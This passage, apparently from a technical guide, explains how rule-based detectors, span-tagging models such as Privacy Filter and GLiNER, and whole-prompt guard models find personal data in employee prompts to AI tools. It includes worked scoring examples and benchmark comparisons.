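The order number could also pass for a patient number from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists NHS numbers as a ten-digit type with a checksum. The first nine digits are multiplied by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, and the results are added. The last digit should equal 11 minus the remainder when that sum is divided by 11. For the order number, the sum is 212 and the remainder is 3, so the last digit should be 8, which it is. About 1 in 11 random ten-digit numbers passes this check.

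If the company also searches for NHS numbers, Presidio would therefore label the order number as a patient number with a score of 1.0. It would also report the phone number match, because it removes overlapping results only when they have the same type.

### Nearby words

Presidio compensates for weak patterns with context words, which can be listed for each type of data. The words for phone numbers are "phone", "number", "telephone", "cell", "cellphone", "mobile" and "call", and those for IBANs are "iban", "bank" and "transaction". If one of them appears shortly before a candidate, Presidio adds 0.35 to the score, then raises the result to 0.4 if it is lower. In Microsoft's *Example 6*, a rule for US zip codes matches any five digits, so its score starts at 0.01. In "My zip code is 90210", the word "zip" brings the score to 0.36, which Presidio then raises to 0.4.

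Context words don't change the score of a card number or IBAN that has passed its checksum, because that score is already 1.0. They matter most for phone numbers. The next table assumes the company has corrected the country list and set the threshold at 0.5.

| What the clerk types | Shah's phone number | Order number |
|---|---|---|
| "order 2079460188" | 0.4, not reported | 0.4, not reported |
| "order number 2079460188" | 0.4, not reported | 0.75, reported as a phone number |

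With the original wording, no threshold can separate the real phone number from the false one. Adding the word "number" makes things worse, because Presidio then reports the order number and misses Shah's phone number. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make it report both. Presidio's default threshold is 0, at which it reports every candidate that passes its tests, so the company has to choose a useful one.

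By default, Presidio checks the five words before a candidate, not counting very common words, and none after it, so it would ignore the label in "020 7946 0123 (mobile)". It also accepts a context word inside a longer word. For example, "cancellation 2079460188" would score 0.75 too, because "cancellation" contains "cell".

Tables pasted from a spreadsheet cause a different problem because the heading "Phone" appears only once, perhaps hundreds of words before the number in the last row. An application can pass the column name to Presidio as extra context, but it first has to identify the columns in the pasted text.

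### Purview's rules

Microsoft Purview, a commercial product for finding and protecting data across an organisation, uses similar rules called sensitive information types. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a primary element, such as a regular expression with or without a checksum, finds the candidate, and supporting elements, such as keywords, add evidence. The rule also sets a confidence level and how close together the elements must be.

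Presidio adds a fixed bonus for context, while a Purview rule can set a separate confidence level for each combination of evidence. In Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server*, an Australian medical account number gets a confidence of 85 if its checksum passes and 95 if a keyword such as "medicare" is also nearby. The rule for Argentine identity numbers requires a keyword, and a match gets 75. Requiring a keyword is sensible for short numbers without a checksum, but it misses numbers pasted without a label.

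Both of these rules look for keywords within 300 characters, a much wider window than Presidio's five words. The clerk's prompt is about 150 characters long, so under such a rule one keyword anywhere in it could support every matching number. Microsoft's *Removing support for relaxed proximity matching in out-of-box sensitive information types* (2026) announced stricter distance rules for Purview's built-in types. The change was meant to reduce false alarms but, according to the notice, may also reduce detections.

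A rule can also require a person's name nearby. Cisco Umbrella's *EU Personal Identifiers*, which documents a network security service, describes a rule that requires an identifier to be within ten terms of both a person's name and a relevant keyword. This is closer to the legal idea of personal data because the rule checks for a link to a person. It would probably ignore the supplier's IBAN, which has no keyword beside it and comes more than ten words after Shah's name. It would probably also miss Shah's phone number, which has her name nearby but no keyword.

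### Names and addresses

Names have no format that separates them from other text. A pattern for two capitalised words would match "Priya Shah", but also "Purchase Order" and "Kind Regards", and it would miss "priya". A list of first names includes Mark, Grace and Will, which are also ordinary English words. Presidio detects people and places with a language-processing model instead of a regular expression.

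Parts of an address can have a fixed format, as British postcodes do. But "the flat above the bakery on Mill Lane" has no postcode and could still be enough for someone to find the home. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) uses a model to detect names and addresses, and rules to detect structured data such as card numbers.

Rules work better when the data are already in columns. If most values in a column look like phone numbers, an odd one among them probably is one too, but a single number in a paragraph has no such context. According to Microsoft, Purview Data Map, its catalogue of an organisation's data, does not apply several classifications to unstructured text such as PDFs, including people's names, dates of birth and US phone numbers. It also excludes email addresses, which are easy to recognise, so difficulty cannot be the only reason for the exclusions.

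### Patterns for a company's own numbers

General tools don't come with patterns for a particular company's customer or employee numbers. If these have a distinctive format, the company should write its own pattern. Cloudflare gives the example `EMP-[0-9]{6}`, which matches EMP- followed by six digits, and suggests using such patterns alongside its AI detector. Microsoft gives Australian government bodies similar advice for Purview, and its examples include clearance IDs and freedom-of-information request numbers.

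The prefix makes this pattern reliable, because the letters EMP followed by a hyphen and six digits rarely occur by accident. A pattern for a customer number that is only six digits would also match invoice numbers, amounts of money and dates. The company could require a keyword nearby or add a prefix when it next changes its numbering system. A prefix would also help the people who have to tell these numbers apart.

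Employees do not always copy the format exactly, so the Cloudflare pattern would miss "employee 482910" and, unless the company turns off case sensitivity, "emp-482910". It would also match the first part of EMP-4829107, which has one digit too many. Cloudflare's custom rules search the raw web request, a larger structure that includes the prompt, and inspect only a limited amount of it. A customer number near the end of a long pasted file could be beyond that limit.

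### Matching against company records

A company with a list of its customers' phone and account numbers can check candidates against it. Purview supports this with Microsoft's exact data match feature. Typically, a pattern first finds anything that might be a phone number. The guard then puts it into a standard form, for instance by removing spaces and adding the country code, and looks it up in the list. The order number would not match unless it was also a customer's phone number.

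This method can also distinguish between types of contact, which a pattern cannot. If the records show which customers are private individuals, the guard can block their phone numbers and let a supplier's switchboard number through. The method depends on up-to-date records, so a number that a customer changed last week may not match.

The standard form has to be strict enough to keep different numbers separate. SAS's matching tool groups similar phone numbers to find duplicate records, and at its default setting it puts (11) 96789-1234 and (11) 96789-1230 in the same group. That may help when cleaning up a database, but here it could link a stranger's number to a customer.

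The list needs protection because it collects the data the company is trying to keep in. These guards often store a hash of each value, a code that a program can easily compute from the value but cannot directly reverse. Hashing alone gives phone numbers little protection, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

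For smaller jobs, Presidio has simpler tools called deny lists and allow lists. A deny list contains words that Presidio should always report, with a default score of 1.0. Because Presidio ignores case by default, a deny list that includes the first name Will would also flag "will" in ordinary sentences. An allow list removes approved values from the results. The supplier could add its own IBAN to stop false alarms about that account in every payment reminder. By default, however, the text must match exactly, so GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 would not cover the same IBAN written without spaces.

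Exact matching works best for people whose details the company already stores in a consistent form. It cannot detect the details of a new enquirer, a customer's relative or a job applicant. The Eindhoven uploads included CVs, and a search based on the municipality's records of residents could easily have missed an applicant who lived elsewhere.

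## Models that mark personal data inside the prompt

Span detectors based on language models find personal data from its position and the words around it, much as a person finds the applicant's name in an unfamiliar CV. They learn to do this from texts in which the personal data is already marked.

These models commonly use one of two designs. A token classifier, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter (released in April 2026), labels every small piece of the text and then joins neighbouring pieces into items. A span scorer, such as the GLiNER family of small open models, compares longer stretches of text with the names of the data types the company is looking for.

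### Thirty-three scores per token

Language models split text into tokens, which are short words, parts of words or groups of digits. Privacy Filter gives each token 33 scores. One is for background, meaning text that is not personal data. Each of the other 32 pairs one of the filter's eight labels with one of four positions, depending on whether the token begins an item, is inside it, ends it or is the whole item. If "Priya" and "Shah" are one token each, "Priya" should be marked begin-`private_person` and "Shah" end-`private_person`.

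The positions separate neighbouring items. If the clerk pastes "Priya Shah Tom Baker" from a table without commas, a new "begin" at "Tom" marks the start of a second name. Labels without positions would produce one four-word name.

Triton AI's *Privacy Filter*, the documentation for a copy of the model hosted at UC San Diego, describes the raw output as a table of scores with one row per token and 33 columns. The user's software has to turn this table into marked text. The documentation warns that the obvious method, picking the highest score in each row, can give inconsistent boundaries.

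### Choosing a legal sequence of labels

In this example, each of the three groups of digits in Shah's phone number is one token, and the text ends after the last group. The table gives invented scores for background and for the four `private_phone` positions. A higher score means the label is more likely.

| Token | Background | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 020 | 2 | **6** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
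| 7946 | **5** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0123 | 2 | 0 | 1 | **6** | 3 |

The highest-scoring labels are begin for 020, background for 7946 and end for 0123. This sequence is invalid because the phone number ends without having started again after the background token. Software that masked only the tokens marked as part of a phone number would leave 7946 in the prompt.

Privacy Filter instead picks the legal sequence with the highest total. After "begin", the next token must be "inside" or "end" with the same label, and neither can follow background. Of the 125 ways to label these three tokens, 13 are legal. The best is begin, inside, end, with a total of 6 + 4 + 6 = 16. The second-best marks 020 and 0123 as two separate phone numbers and has a total of 11.

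Each extra token multiplies the number of possible label sequences by 33, so listing them all is impractical for a whole prompt. Viterbi decoding, a standard algorithm, instead works from left to right and keeps only the best legal total for each label at each token.

| Best total for a sequence ending in | 020 | 7946 | 0123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Begin | 6 | 4 | not legal at the end of the text |
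| Inside | not legal at the start | 10 | not legal at the end of the text |
| End | not legal at the start | 7 | **16** |
| Single | 3 | 5 | 11 |

For example, "inside" at 7946 can only follow "begin" at 020, so its total is 6 + 4 = 10. "End" at 0123 can follow "begin" (4) or "inside" (10), and the algorithm keeps the higher-scoring option, which gives 10 + 6 = 16. It then traces the highest total back through the table to recover the three labels. Each step uses only the previous column, so the amount of computation is proportional to the length of the prompt.

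Decoding guarantees that the marks are well formed, but they can still be wrong. If the background scores had been high enough at all three tokens, the best legal sequence would have left the number unmarked.

### Settings for precision and recall

The decoder can also add a fixed amount to the total whenever a sequence takes a particular kind of step. Privacy Filter has six settings for these amounts, and *Interface*, a documentation page for a software package that runs the filter, lists a default of zero for each.

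| Step | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| Background to background | Fewer detections and fewer false alarms |
| Background to begin or single | More detections and higher recall |
| Begin or inside to inside | Longer items |
| Begin or inside to end | Shorter items |
| End or single to background | Favours ordinary text after an item |
| End or single to begin or single | Favours items directly next to each other |

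*Interface* gives the opposite direction for the step from background into an item. That looks like a mistake, because positive values encourage a step under the page's general rule.

To reduce false alarms, the company could add 4 to the score for every step from background to background. Labelling all three tokens of Shah's number as background would then score 2 + 5 + 2, plus 4 for each of the two steps, for a total of 17. That is higher than the 16 for marking her number, so the filter would no longer mark it.

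These settings work roughly like Presidio's threshold, but they apply to all eight labels alike, so they cannot make the filter stricter for account numbers than for names. De Bourcy and colleagues chose their own values by measuring precision, recall, F1 and F2 on texts kept out of training. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, which suits a company that would rather mask too much than too little.

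### From text generator to classifier

OpenAI first trained the model to write text, as it did its open gpt-oss models. OpenAI then replaced the output layer, which scored every possible next token, with one that produces the 33 scores. The model therefore started its new task having already learned general patterns of language, including what tends to surround a name or an address.

They also let the converted model use the words on both sides of a token. A text generator works from left to right, so it can use only earlier tokens when processing each one. In "020 7946 0123 is her mobile", the word "mobile" helps identify the number but comes after it. Presidio's context rules also ignore later words by default.

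The filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but in each of its eight layers a token can draw only on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. Information passes from layer to layer, so a clue can affect the label of a token at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away. In a long pasted spreadsheet, the heading "Phone" therefore cannot influence the label of a number several thousand tokens further down.

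The model has 1.5 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 50 million of them, because every layer contains 128 small networks and sends each token through four. OpenAI wanted the filter to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so that text can be checked before it leaves the employee's computer.

De Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on public and synthetic texts. Where the public texts lacked labels, a model from the GPT-5 family added them, using two prompt formats and two levels of reasoning effort. Privacy Filter therefore learned what to treat as private partly from another language model's judgements. For the synthetic texts, the researchers varied the format of a personal detail, inserted it into a natural passage and used automatic checks to discard bad examples, such as passages that contained extra personal data.

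An example in OpenAI's release post suggests that the filter masks more than its label definitions cover. In a business email about a product rollout, it masks the sender's and recipient's names, the email address and the phone number. It also masks the product's launch date as a `private_date` and a project file number as an `account_number`, though neither identifies a private person. The clerk's order number should stay unmarked under the wording of the definitions, but this example suggests the filter may well mark it.

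### GLiNER and labels written in words

Privacy Filter has eight labels fixed in its output layer, while GLiNER users supply their own labels as words each time they run the model. An example in *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) uses the text "Email john.smith@acme.com or call +1 415 555 0199." and the labels "email", "phone_number" and "person". The model scores stretches of the text against each label and returns those that reach a threshold, here 0.5.

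The clerk's prompt, split at the spaces, has 25 words and therefore 234 stretches of up to 12 words. The model scores each stretch for each of three labels, giving 702 scores. "Priya Shah" should score high for "person", and "to Priya Shah" somewhat lower. Because the model scores whole stretches, it does not need to repair a broken sequence of labels.

GLiNER2-PII, which has about 0.3 billion parameters, lets a company change its list of labels without retraining. It covers 42 types of personal data, including IBANs and passport numbers, which Privacy Filter doesn't label separately. The types can also overlap, so the model can mark a first name separately within a full name.

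Although users can choose any label, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *RedactionBench* that GLiNER models performed best with the labels they were trained on. A company could use "supplier's bank account" as a label, but it would have to test whether the model can tell a supplier's account from a customer's. Long lists of labels also slow detection, because most versions process the label names again with every prompt.

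### GLiNER Guard

GLiNER Guard adds safety classification to this design, so the model marks personal data and classifies the whole text as harmful or not in one pass. Minko and colleagues trained it on 467,273 examples, only 108,702 of which had span labels. Two compact versions have about 146 million parameters each, and a larger one, Omni, has 209 million. One of the compact versions processes labels separately from the text, so it can store and reuse the results for a fixed list of labels.

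Minko and colleagues tested GLiNER Guard on 1,810 synthetic Russian texts that two people had checked. The table compares F1 scores for the model alone with those for the full system, which also merges fragments. It covers names and addresses, the only types that the full system leaves to the model. The researchers built Omni from GLiNER2 Multi, a general model.

| Model | Names, model alone | Names, full system | Addresses, model alone | Addresses, full system |
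|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, compact | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| GLiNER Guard, compact with stored labels | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| GLiNER2 Multi | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The models scored near zero on addresses because they often marked the city, street and flat number separately, while the test counted only a single mark over the whole address. Merging the fragments fixed much of this problem. For the two larger models, however, the same processing lowered the scores for names, apparently because they more often marked parts of a name.

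Leaving phone numbers to rules makes sense for the compact versions, because the rules reached an F1 of 0.60 on phone numbers, compared with 0.22 for the main compact model alone. But Omni alone reached 0.87, so a system built around it loses accuracy on phone numbers by using the rules. For card numbers, the rules did better, at 0.96 against Omni's 0.69. Phone formats differ between countries, so a company outside Russia should repeat the phone comparison before relying on it.

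The main compact version handled 194 requests per second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and completed 99% of them within 0.9 seconds. With one request at a time, each took about 0.02 seconds. The researchers trained the models on texts of at most 384 tokens, so a company would probably have to split a long pasted file.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, timed other detectors on 600 real chatbot inputs, using a different processor. Privacy Filter took a median of 174 milliseconds, even though it uses few parameters per token. A GLiNER model from NVIDIA took 77 milliseconds, and GLiNER2-PII took 27. Hsu and Berlin's own detector, which has 141 million parameters, took 20. It has one output that scores whether each of 12 types of personal data occurs anywhere in the text, and another that labels tokens. The detector keeps a labeled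 item only if the first output also found its type. This removes some text that only resembles personal data, so Hsu and Berlin could set a lower threshold for labeling tokens and find more items.

### Three ways to count a correct mark

Published scores for these models depend heavily on what the researchers count as correct. Suppose a detector marks "7946 0123" in the clerk's prompt but misses "020", where each group of digits is again one token.

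| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.80 |
| Any overlap with the right item | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Exact span | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 |

Exact-span scoring counts this as one missed item and one false alarm, which seems harsh because an area code by itself reveals little. Overlap scoring seems too generous if the detector marks "Priya" and leaves "Shah" in the text. Token scoring gives partial credit, but it gives long items more weight, so a 12-token address counts as much as six two-token names.

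In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) scored five detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data. They used more than one scoring rule.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 |

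Privacy Filter scores much higher than GLiNER when any overlap counts as a match, but lower when only exact spans count. One likely reason is that the test labels parts of a name separately, while Privacy Filter is trained to mark a name as one item. The overlap score is probably more relevant for a company that only wants to mask the data, though it can count a match even when part of the data is left unmasked.

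### Privacy Filter's benchmark results

De Bourcy and colleagues tested the filter on the test split of PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic AI4Privacy dataset that they did not use to train it. They report a token F1 of 0.960, with precision of 0.940 and recall of 0.980, and an exact-span F1 of 0.926. After label corrections, the two F1 scores rise to 0.974 and 0.942.

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the filter without further training on 32 benchmarks, with exact-span scoring. Some test name recognition in news and encyclopedia text, which is not the filter's purpose. The table gives F1 on the six English benchmarks for personal data, using at most 2,000 texts from each.

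| Test data | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Nemotron-PII (mixed synthetic text) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Gretel (financial documents) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY (medical consultations) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal questions) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

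Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six, although Uppala ran Presidio with its default settings, which a company would normally adjust. The GLiNER model was a general one from 2024, not one trained for personal data. GPT-4o, also from 2024, did best on financial, medical and legal text. But a company can't simply use a hosted model like GPT-4o to screen prompts, because sending it every prompt would disclose the data to the provider.

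Uppala's precision and recall figures show what lies behind Privacy Filter's F1 scores.

| Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 0.862 | 0.849 |
| Kiji | 0.462 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron-PII | 0.464 | 0.704 |
| Gretel | 0.638 | 0.490 |
| SPY, medical | 0.324 | 0.818 |
| SPY, legal | 0.314 | 0.814 |

On customer-support text, more than half of the filter's marks were wrong by the benchmark's labels. Uppala advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40–55% outside finance, but this is the share of marks that are wrong, not the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. The range is also too low for some of the benchmarks, since the filter's precision on SPY implies that 68–69% of its marks there were wrong. On financial documents, the main problem was low recall. According to Uppala, the filter missed descriptive details such as employers' names and benefits.

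F1 also varies widely for the types that matter most in the clerk's prompt.

| Test data | Email | Phone | Account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 0.969 | 0.933 | 0.958 |
| Kiji | 0.975 | 0.920 | 0.856 |
| Gretel | 0.659 | 0.589 | 0.389 |
| SPY, medical | 0.504 | 0.485 | 0.672 |
| SPY, legal | 0.459 | 0.441 | 0.577 |

The Gretel row is the most relevant to a finance department because its documents are the closest to invoices and payment letters. The filter's score for account numbers on Gretel is less than half its score on AI4Privacy.

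### Label errors and easy test text

On AI4Privacy, Uppala reports an exact-span F1 of 0.855, lower than the 0.926 reported by de Bourcy and colleagues. Uppala's use of a 2,000-text sample may explain some of the difference, and so may the treatment of the labels. Even the baseline scores of de Bourcy and colleagues come from data they had already cleaned, using rules to remove doubtful labels such as those on placeholders like "Unknown".

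The reasoning model that reviewed the disputed labels classified about 10,000 of the filter's extra marks as personal data that was unlabeled in the dataset. These marks were in 8,000 of the nearly 48,000 test texts, or about one in six. Correcting the scores for these missing labels is reasonable, but it can only raise the filter's scores, because the researchers stopped counting these marks as false alarms and made no similar correction to the items the filter had missed. Almost all of the gain is in precision, and recall rises only from 0.980 to 0.981.

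Hsu and Berlin found the opposite error, too many labels, in a later AI4Privacy dataset. They wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of personal data and had GPT-5 Mini relabel the texts. For card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers, 59% to 86% of the texts that had the label in either set had it only in the original, depending on the type. For example, the original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Words that name the type, such as "passport", appeared in only 0.24% of the texts that had the label only in the original set, compared with 54% of those on which both sets agreed.

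Two other language models checked a sample of the rejected labels and agreed with Hsu and Berlin in 68% and 72% of cases. That leaves many doubtful labels, such as one for a number that has the format of a Swiss social security number but no other clue to what it is. A detector can score well on such data by learning which strings look like identifiers. Privacy Filter has a further advantage because its scoring merges passport, tax and bank account numbers into `account_number`, so it can mark YV9022888 correctly without any evidence that it is a passport number.

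Synthetic texts are also short and simple. According to Brynjólfsson and colleagues, the median AI4Privacy text has 3 annotations, while the median document in their own benchmark has 108. Another problem is that public detectors are often trained on the same datasets. Zaratiana and colleagues left AI4Privacy out of their evaluation because several of the available models had been trained on it.

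### SPY's rule about the question's author

SPY labels only the asker's own data, so if a detector marks a landlord's name and email address in a request for legal advice, both count as false positives. This helps to explain the low score of 0.459 for email addresses in legal questions, even though email addresses are the easiest contact detail to recognise. Minko and colleagues report that even Presidio found 92% of the labelled email addresses in that part of SPY. They give only recall for SPY because they consider it unfair to compare precision on it.

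The published F1 scores for Privacy Filter on SPY, all without extra training, still vary considerably.

| Source | Scoring rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| de Bourcy and colleagues | Tokens | 0.545 |
| Uppala | Exact span | 0.464 medical, 0.453 legal |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Exact span and correct type | 0.386 medical, 0.360 legal |

Zaratiana and colleagues used only 100 texts of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Their own GLiNER2-PII scored highest in the test, at 0.467 and 0.475. Its precision was also low, at about 0.35, which fits the view that SPY's labelling rule penalises any detector that marks everyone's data.

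A company's own policy is closer to Privacy Filter's rule than to SPY's. The clerk wrote the payment reminder, but the details worth protecting are Shah's. A low SPY score is therefore weak evidence that the filter would raise false alarms in such a prompt.

### Tests closer to real use

RedactionBench consists of 200 documents of up to 10 pages, more than half of them based on real sources such as government forms and company paperwork. People marked the personal data by hand. Some items must always go, such as an API key, while others depend on the context. Brynjólfsson and colleagues score detectors with their own measure, the R-Score:

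R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for false alarms and badly placed marks)

If a document has 10 mandatory items, and a detector covers 8 of them exactly and raises 2 ordinary false alarms, its R-Score is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. Its F1 would be 0.80, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Leaving a context-dependent item unmarked does not lower the R-Score, and covering it cleanly normally doesn't either.

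Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the best GLiNER model scored 0.47, and large general models with software tools scored 0.71. The ranking of the small models agrees with most of Uppala's results. The researchers also asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants' choices matched the benchmark's labels for 89% of the mandatory items but only 48% of the context-dependent ones, so no detector could satisfy everyone on the context-dependent items.

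Hsu and Berlin used 100,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat to set each detector's threshold, separately for each type of personal data, so that it wrongly flagged at most 1 conversation in 1,000. At these thresholds, Privacy Filter still detected 99% of the texts with email addresses in both AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII. For texts with phone numbers, it detected 95% in AI4Privacy and 87% in Nemotron-PII. These figures use the datasets' original labels and count a text as detected if the filter finds the type anywhere in it.

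This result is more encouraging than Uppala's precision figures. If 1 prompt in 100 contained a phone number and the lower recall carried over, a company would get about nine correct phone alarms for each false one. But the test covers only emails and phone numbers, because `account_number` is too broad to compare with the other detectors' labels. The limit on false alarms also comes from general chat, whereas office prompts contain many more order numbers and invoice references.

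### Training a detector on local examples

De Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on different shares of SPY's training data and scored the results by tokens.

| Share of SPY's training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

Training on only 1% of the data more than doubled precision but raised recall by less than a tenth. The filter could evidently find most names and numbers from the start, and it mainly learned which ones SPY leaves unlabelled. A company might teach it to ignore supplier accounts in the same way. That would probably take more examples, because SPY is synthetic and labelled by one consistent rule, while employees labelling real prompts will sometimes disagree.

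Uppala also tested XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model. After fine-tuning on 500 AI4Privacy texts, it reached an F1 of 0.888, compared with 0.855 for Privacy Filter without fine-tuning. On French, German and Spanish customer-support messages, XLM-RoBERTa outscored the untuned Privacy Filter after fine-tuning on only 100 texts.

The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa in two ways. Uppala counted any overlap with the right item as correct for XLM-RoBERTa but required Privacy Filter to match the exact span. XLM-RoBERTa also learned only one label, "PII", so it could not tell a phone number from a passport number. When Uppala trained it on 17 separate types, its F1 was 0.360 with 100 texts and 0.868 with 500. The latter was barely above Privacy Filter's score, even with the looser rule.

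Uppala did not train Privacy Filter on the same examples, so the test does not show which model a company with 500 labelled prompts should choose. On SPY's medical texts, XLM-RoBERTa scored only 0.477 after training on all 3,592 available examples. Minko and colleagues report that DeBERTa, a similar model, found at least 88% of every kind of labelled item in SPY after training on that dataset. The low score may therefore reflect Uppala's training set-up more than how much a small model can learn from a few thousand texts.

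## Guard models that judge the whole prompt

Many whole-prompt guards generate their classification as ordinary text. Software wraps the employee's prompt in instructions, and the model outputs a word such as "Unsafe" and the name of a category. These guards keep the original output layer of a text-generating model, whereas OpenAI built Privacy Filter by replacing that layer with one that scores labels.

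### Turning a language model into a classifier

Qwen3Guard works this way, using a template that contains a task description, the safety policy, the list of categories, the conversation to check and the required response format. The clerk's reminder to Priya Shah would go into the conversation slot as material to classify. The guard should then output one of three verdicts, "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe", and a category if one applies.

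A general language model might start writing the reminder instead of following the instructions. To prevent this, the Qwen Team trained the guard on over 1.19 million labelled examples. About 41% were prompts and the rest were answers. Some examples came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so the guard would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. A pair for contact data might be a request for Priya Shah's home address and a request for the address of the company's Leeds office.

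The guard comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects.

### The verdict word as a score

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. When the guard reaches the verdict, software can read the probabilities of the three verdict words instead of using only the word the guard picks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.70 for "Safe", 0.22 for "Controversial" and 0.08 for "Unsafe". The written verdict is "Safe", but the company can add the other two probabilities to get a score of 0.30 and raise an alarm if its threshold is 0.25.

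These scores are useful for ranking prompts but, like Presidio's, they are not measured probabilities of a violation. The company therefore has to choose the threshold by testing it on its own labelled prompts. If a guard writes out its reasoning first, the score is usually less informative, because the reasoning mostly settles the verdict in advance and one word gets nearly all the probability.

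Some software doesn't pass on the probability. *nemotron content safety*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a wrapper around one of NVIDIA's guards, lists a verdict and the model's raw text among the outputs, but no score. The wrapper also fails any prompt for which it can't find a verdict, a precaution needed when a guard outputs free text.

Qwen3Guard doesn't give a score, but users can choose between two modes. Strict mode treats prompts labeled "Controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. The better mode depends heavily on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter version, F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, was 0.689 in strict mode and 0.828 in loose mode. On the first Aegis dataset, strict mode did better, with an F1 of 0.914 compared with 0.760 for loose mode.

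The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 0.900 for this version on English prompts, but that figure uses the better mode for each of the seven benchmarks. A company has to choose one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 0.86. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports lower averages of 0.842 for loose mode and 0.768 for strict mode on a different mix of text benchmarks. That mix includes two sets designed to catch overcautious models, which probably explains why strict mode did worse. All of these benchmarks measure harm in general, so none shows how well Qwen3Guard detects contact data.

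### Protect's privacy adapter

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports separate results for privacy. It describes a guard from the company FutureAGI that checks text, images and audio for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The guard's verdict is either "Passed" or "Failed".

The guard starts from Gemma 3n, a small open model from Google, and adds a separate adapter for each of the four risks. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. Because the adapters are separate, FutureAGI can retrain the privacy check without changing the others. For a 2,048-by-2,048 weight matrix, which has about 4.2 million numbers, an adapter of the kind used in Protect would add two thin matrices with 32,768 numbers in total, less than 1% as many.

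Avinash and colleagues trained the privacy adapter on 8,949 examples, most of them images. Of the 1,976 text examples, 481 were violations. The examples came from public datasets and private company collections, and many of the original labels turned out to reflect keywords rather than meaning. The researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write out its reasoning and propose a new label for each example, then checked samples of the changes by hand.

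Gemini's review changed 20.9% of the text labels across the four risks. It relabeled 9,738 texts from violation to harmless and only 341 from harmless to violation. If the privacy texts followed the same pattern, Protect learned a considerably more lenient standard than the one in the original datasets. That is probably an advantage in an office, where a text that mentions a bank account is often harmless.

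### Verdicts with and without explanations

Avinash and colleagues trained the adapter to answer in four formats. The table shows F1 for violations on the privacy texts.

| Format | What the model writes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Verdict only | 0.693 |
| Thinking | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.612 |
| Explanation | Verdict, then a short explanation | 0.747 |
| Comprehensive | Reasoning, verdict, explanation | 0.629 |

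Reasoning before the verdict made the results worse. Both formats that begin with reasoning scored below the original Gemma model, which reached 0.652 without an adapter. After reading some of the outputs, the researchers suspected that the model was overthinking and following speculative arguments.

The best format puts the explanation after the verdict. The model has already written the verdict by then, so the explanation cannot affect it, and any benefit must come from training on explanations. The explanation an employee receives is therefore a justification written afterwards, and it might not describe how the model reached its verdict.

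This order also saves time. The model took a median of 65 milliseconds to reach the verdict and 653 milliseconds to finish the explanation. For 99% of the texts, the verdict arrived within about 77 milliseconds and the full explanation within about 1.1 seconds. The company can block or forward the prompt as soon as the verdict appears, and store the explanation for an auditor.

### Counting Protect's errors

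The privacy test had 495 texts, of which 121 were violations and 374 were harmless. Avinash and colleagues report F1 and accuracy (the share of all texts that the guard classified correctly), which is enough to work out how many violations each guard caught. Protect's accuracy was 85.66%, so it made 14.34% × 495 = 71 errors. F1 can also be written this way:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + errors)

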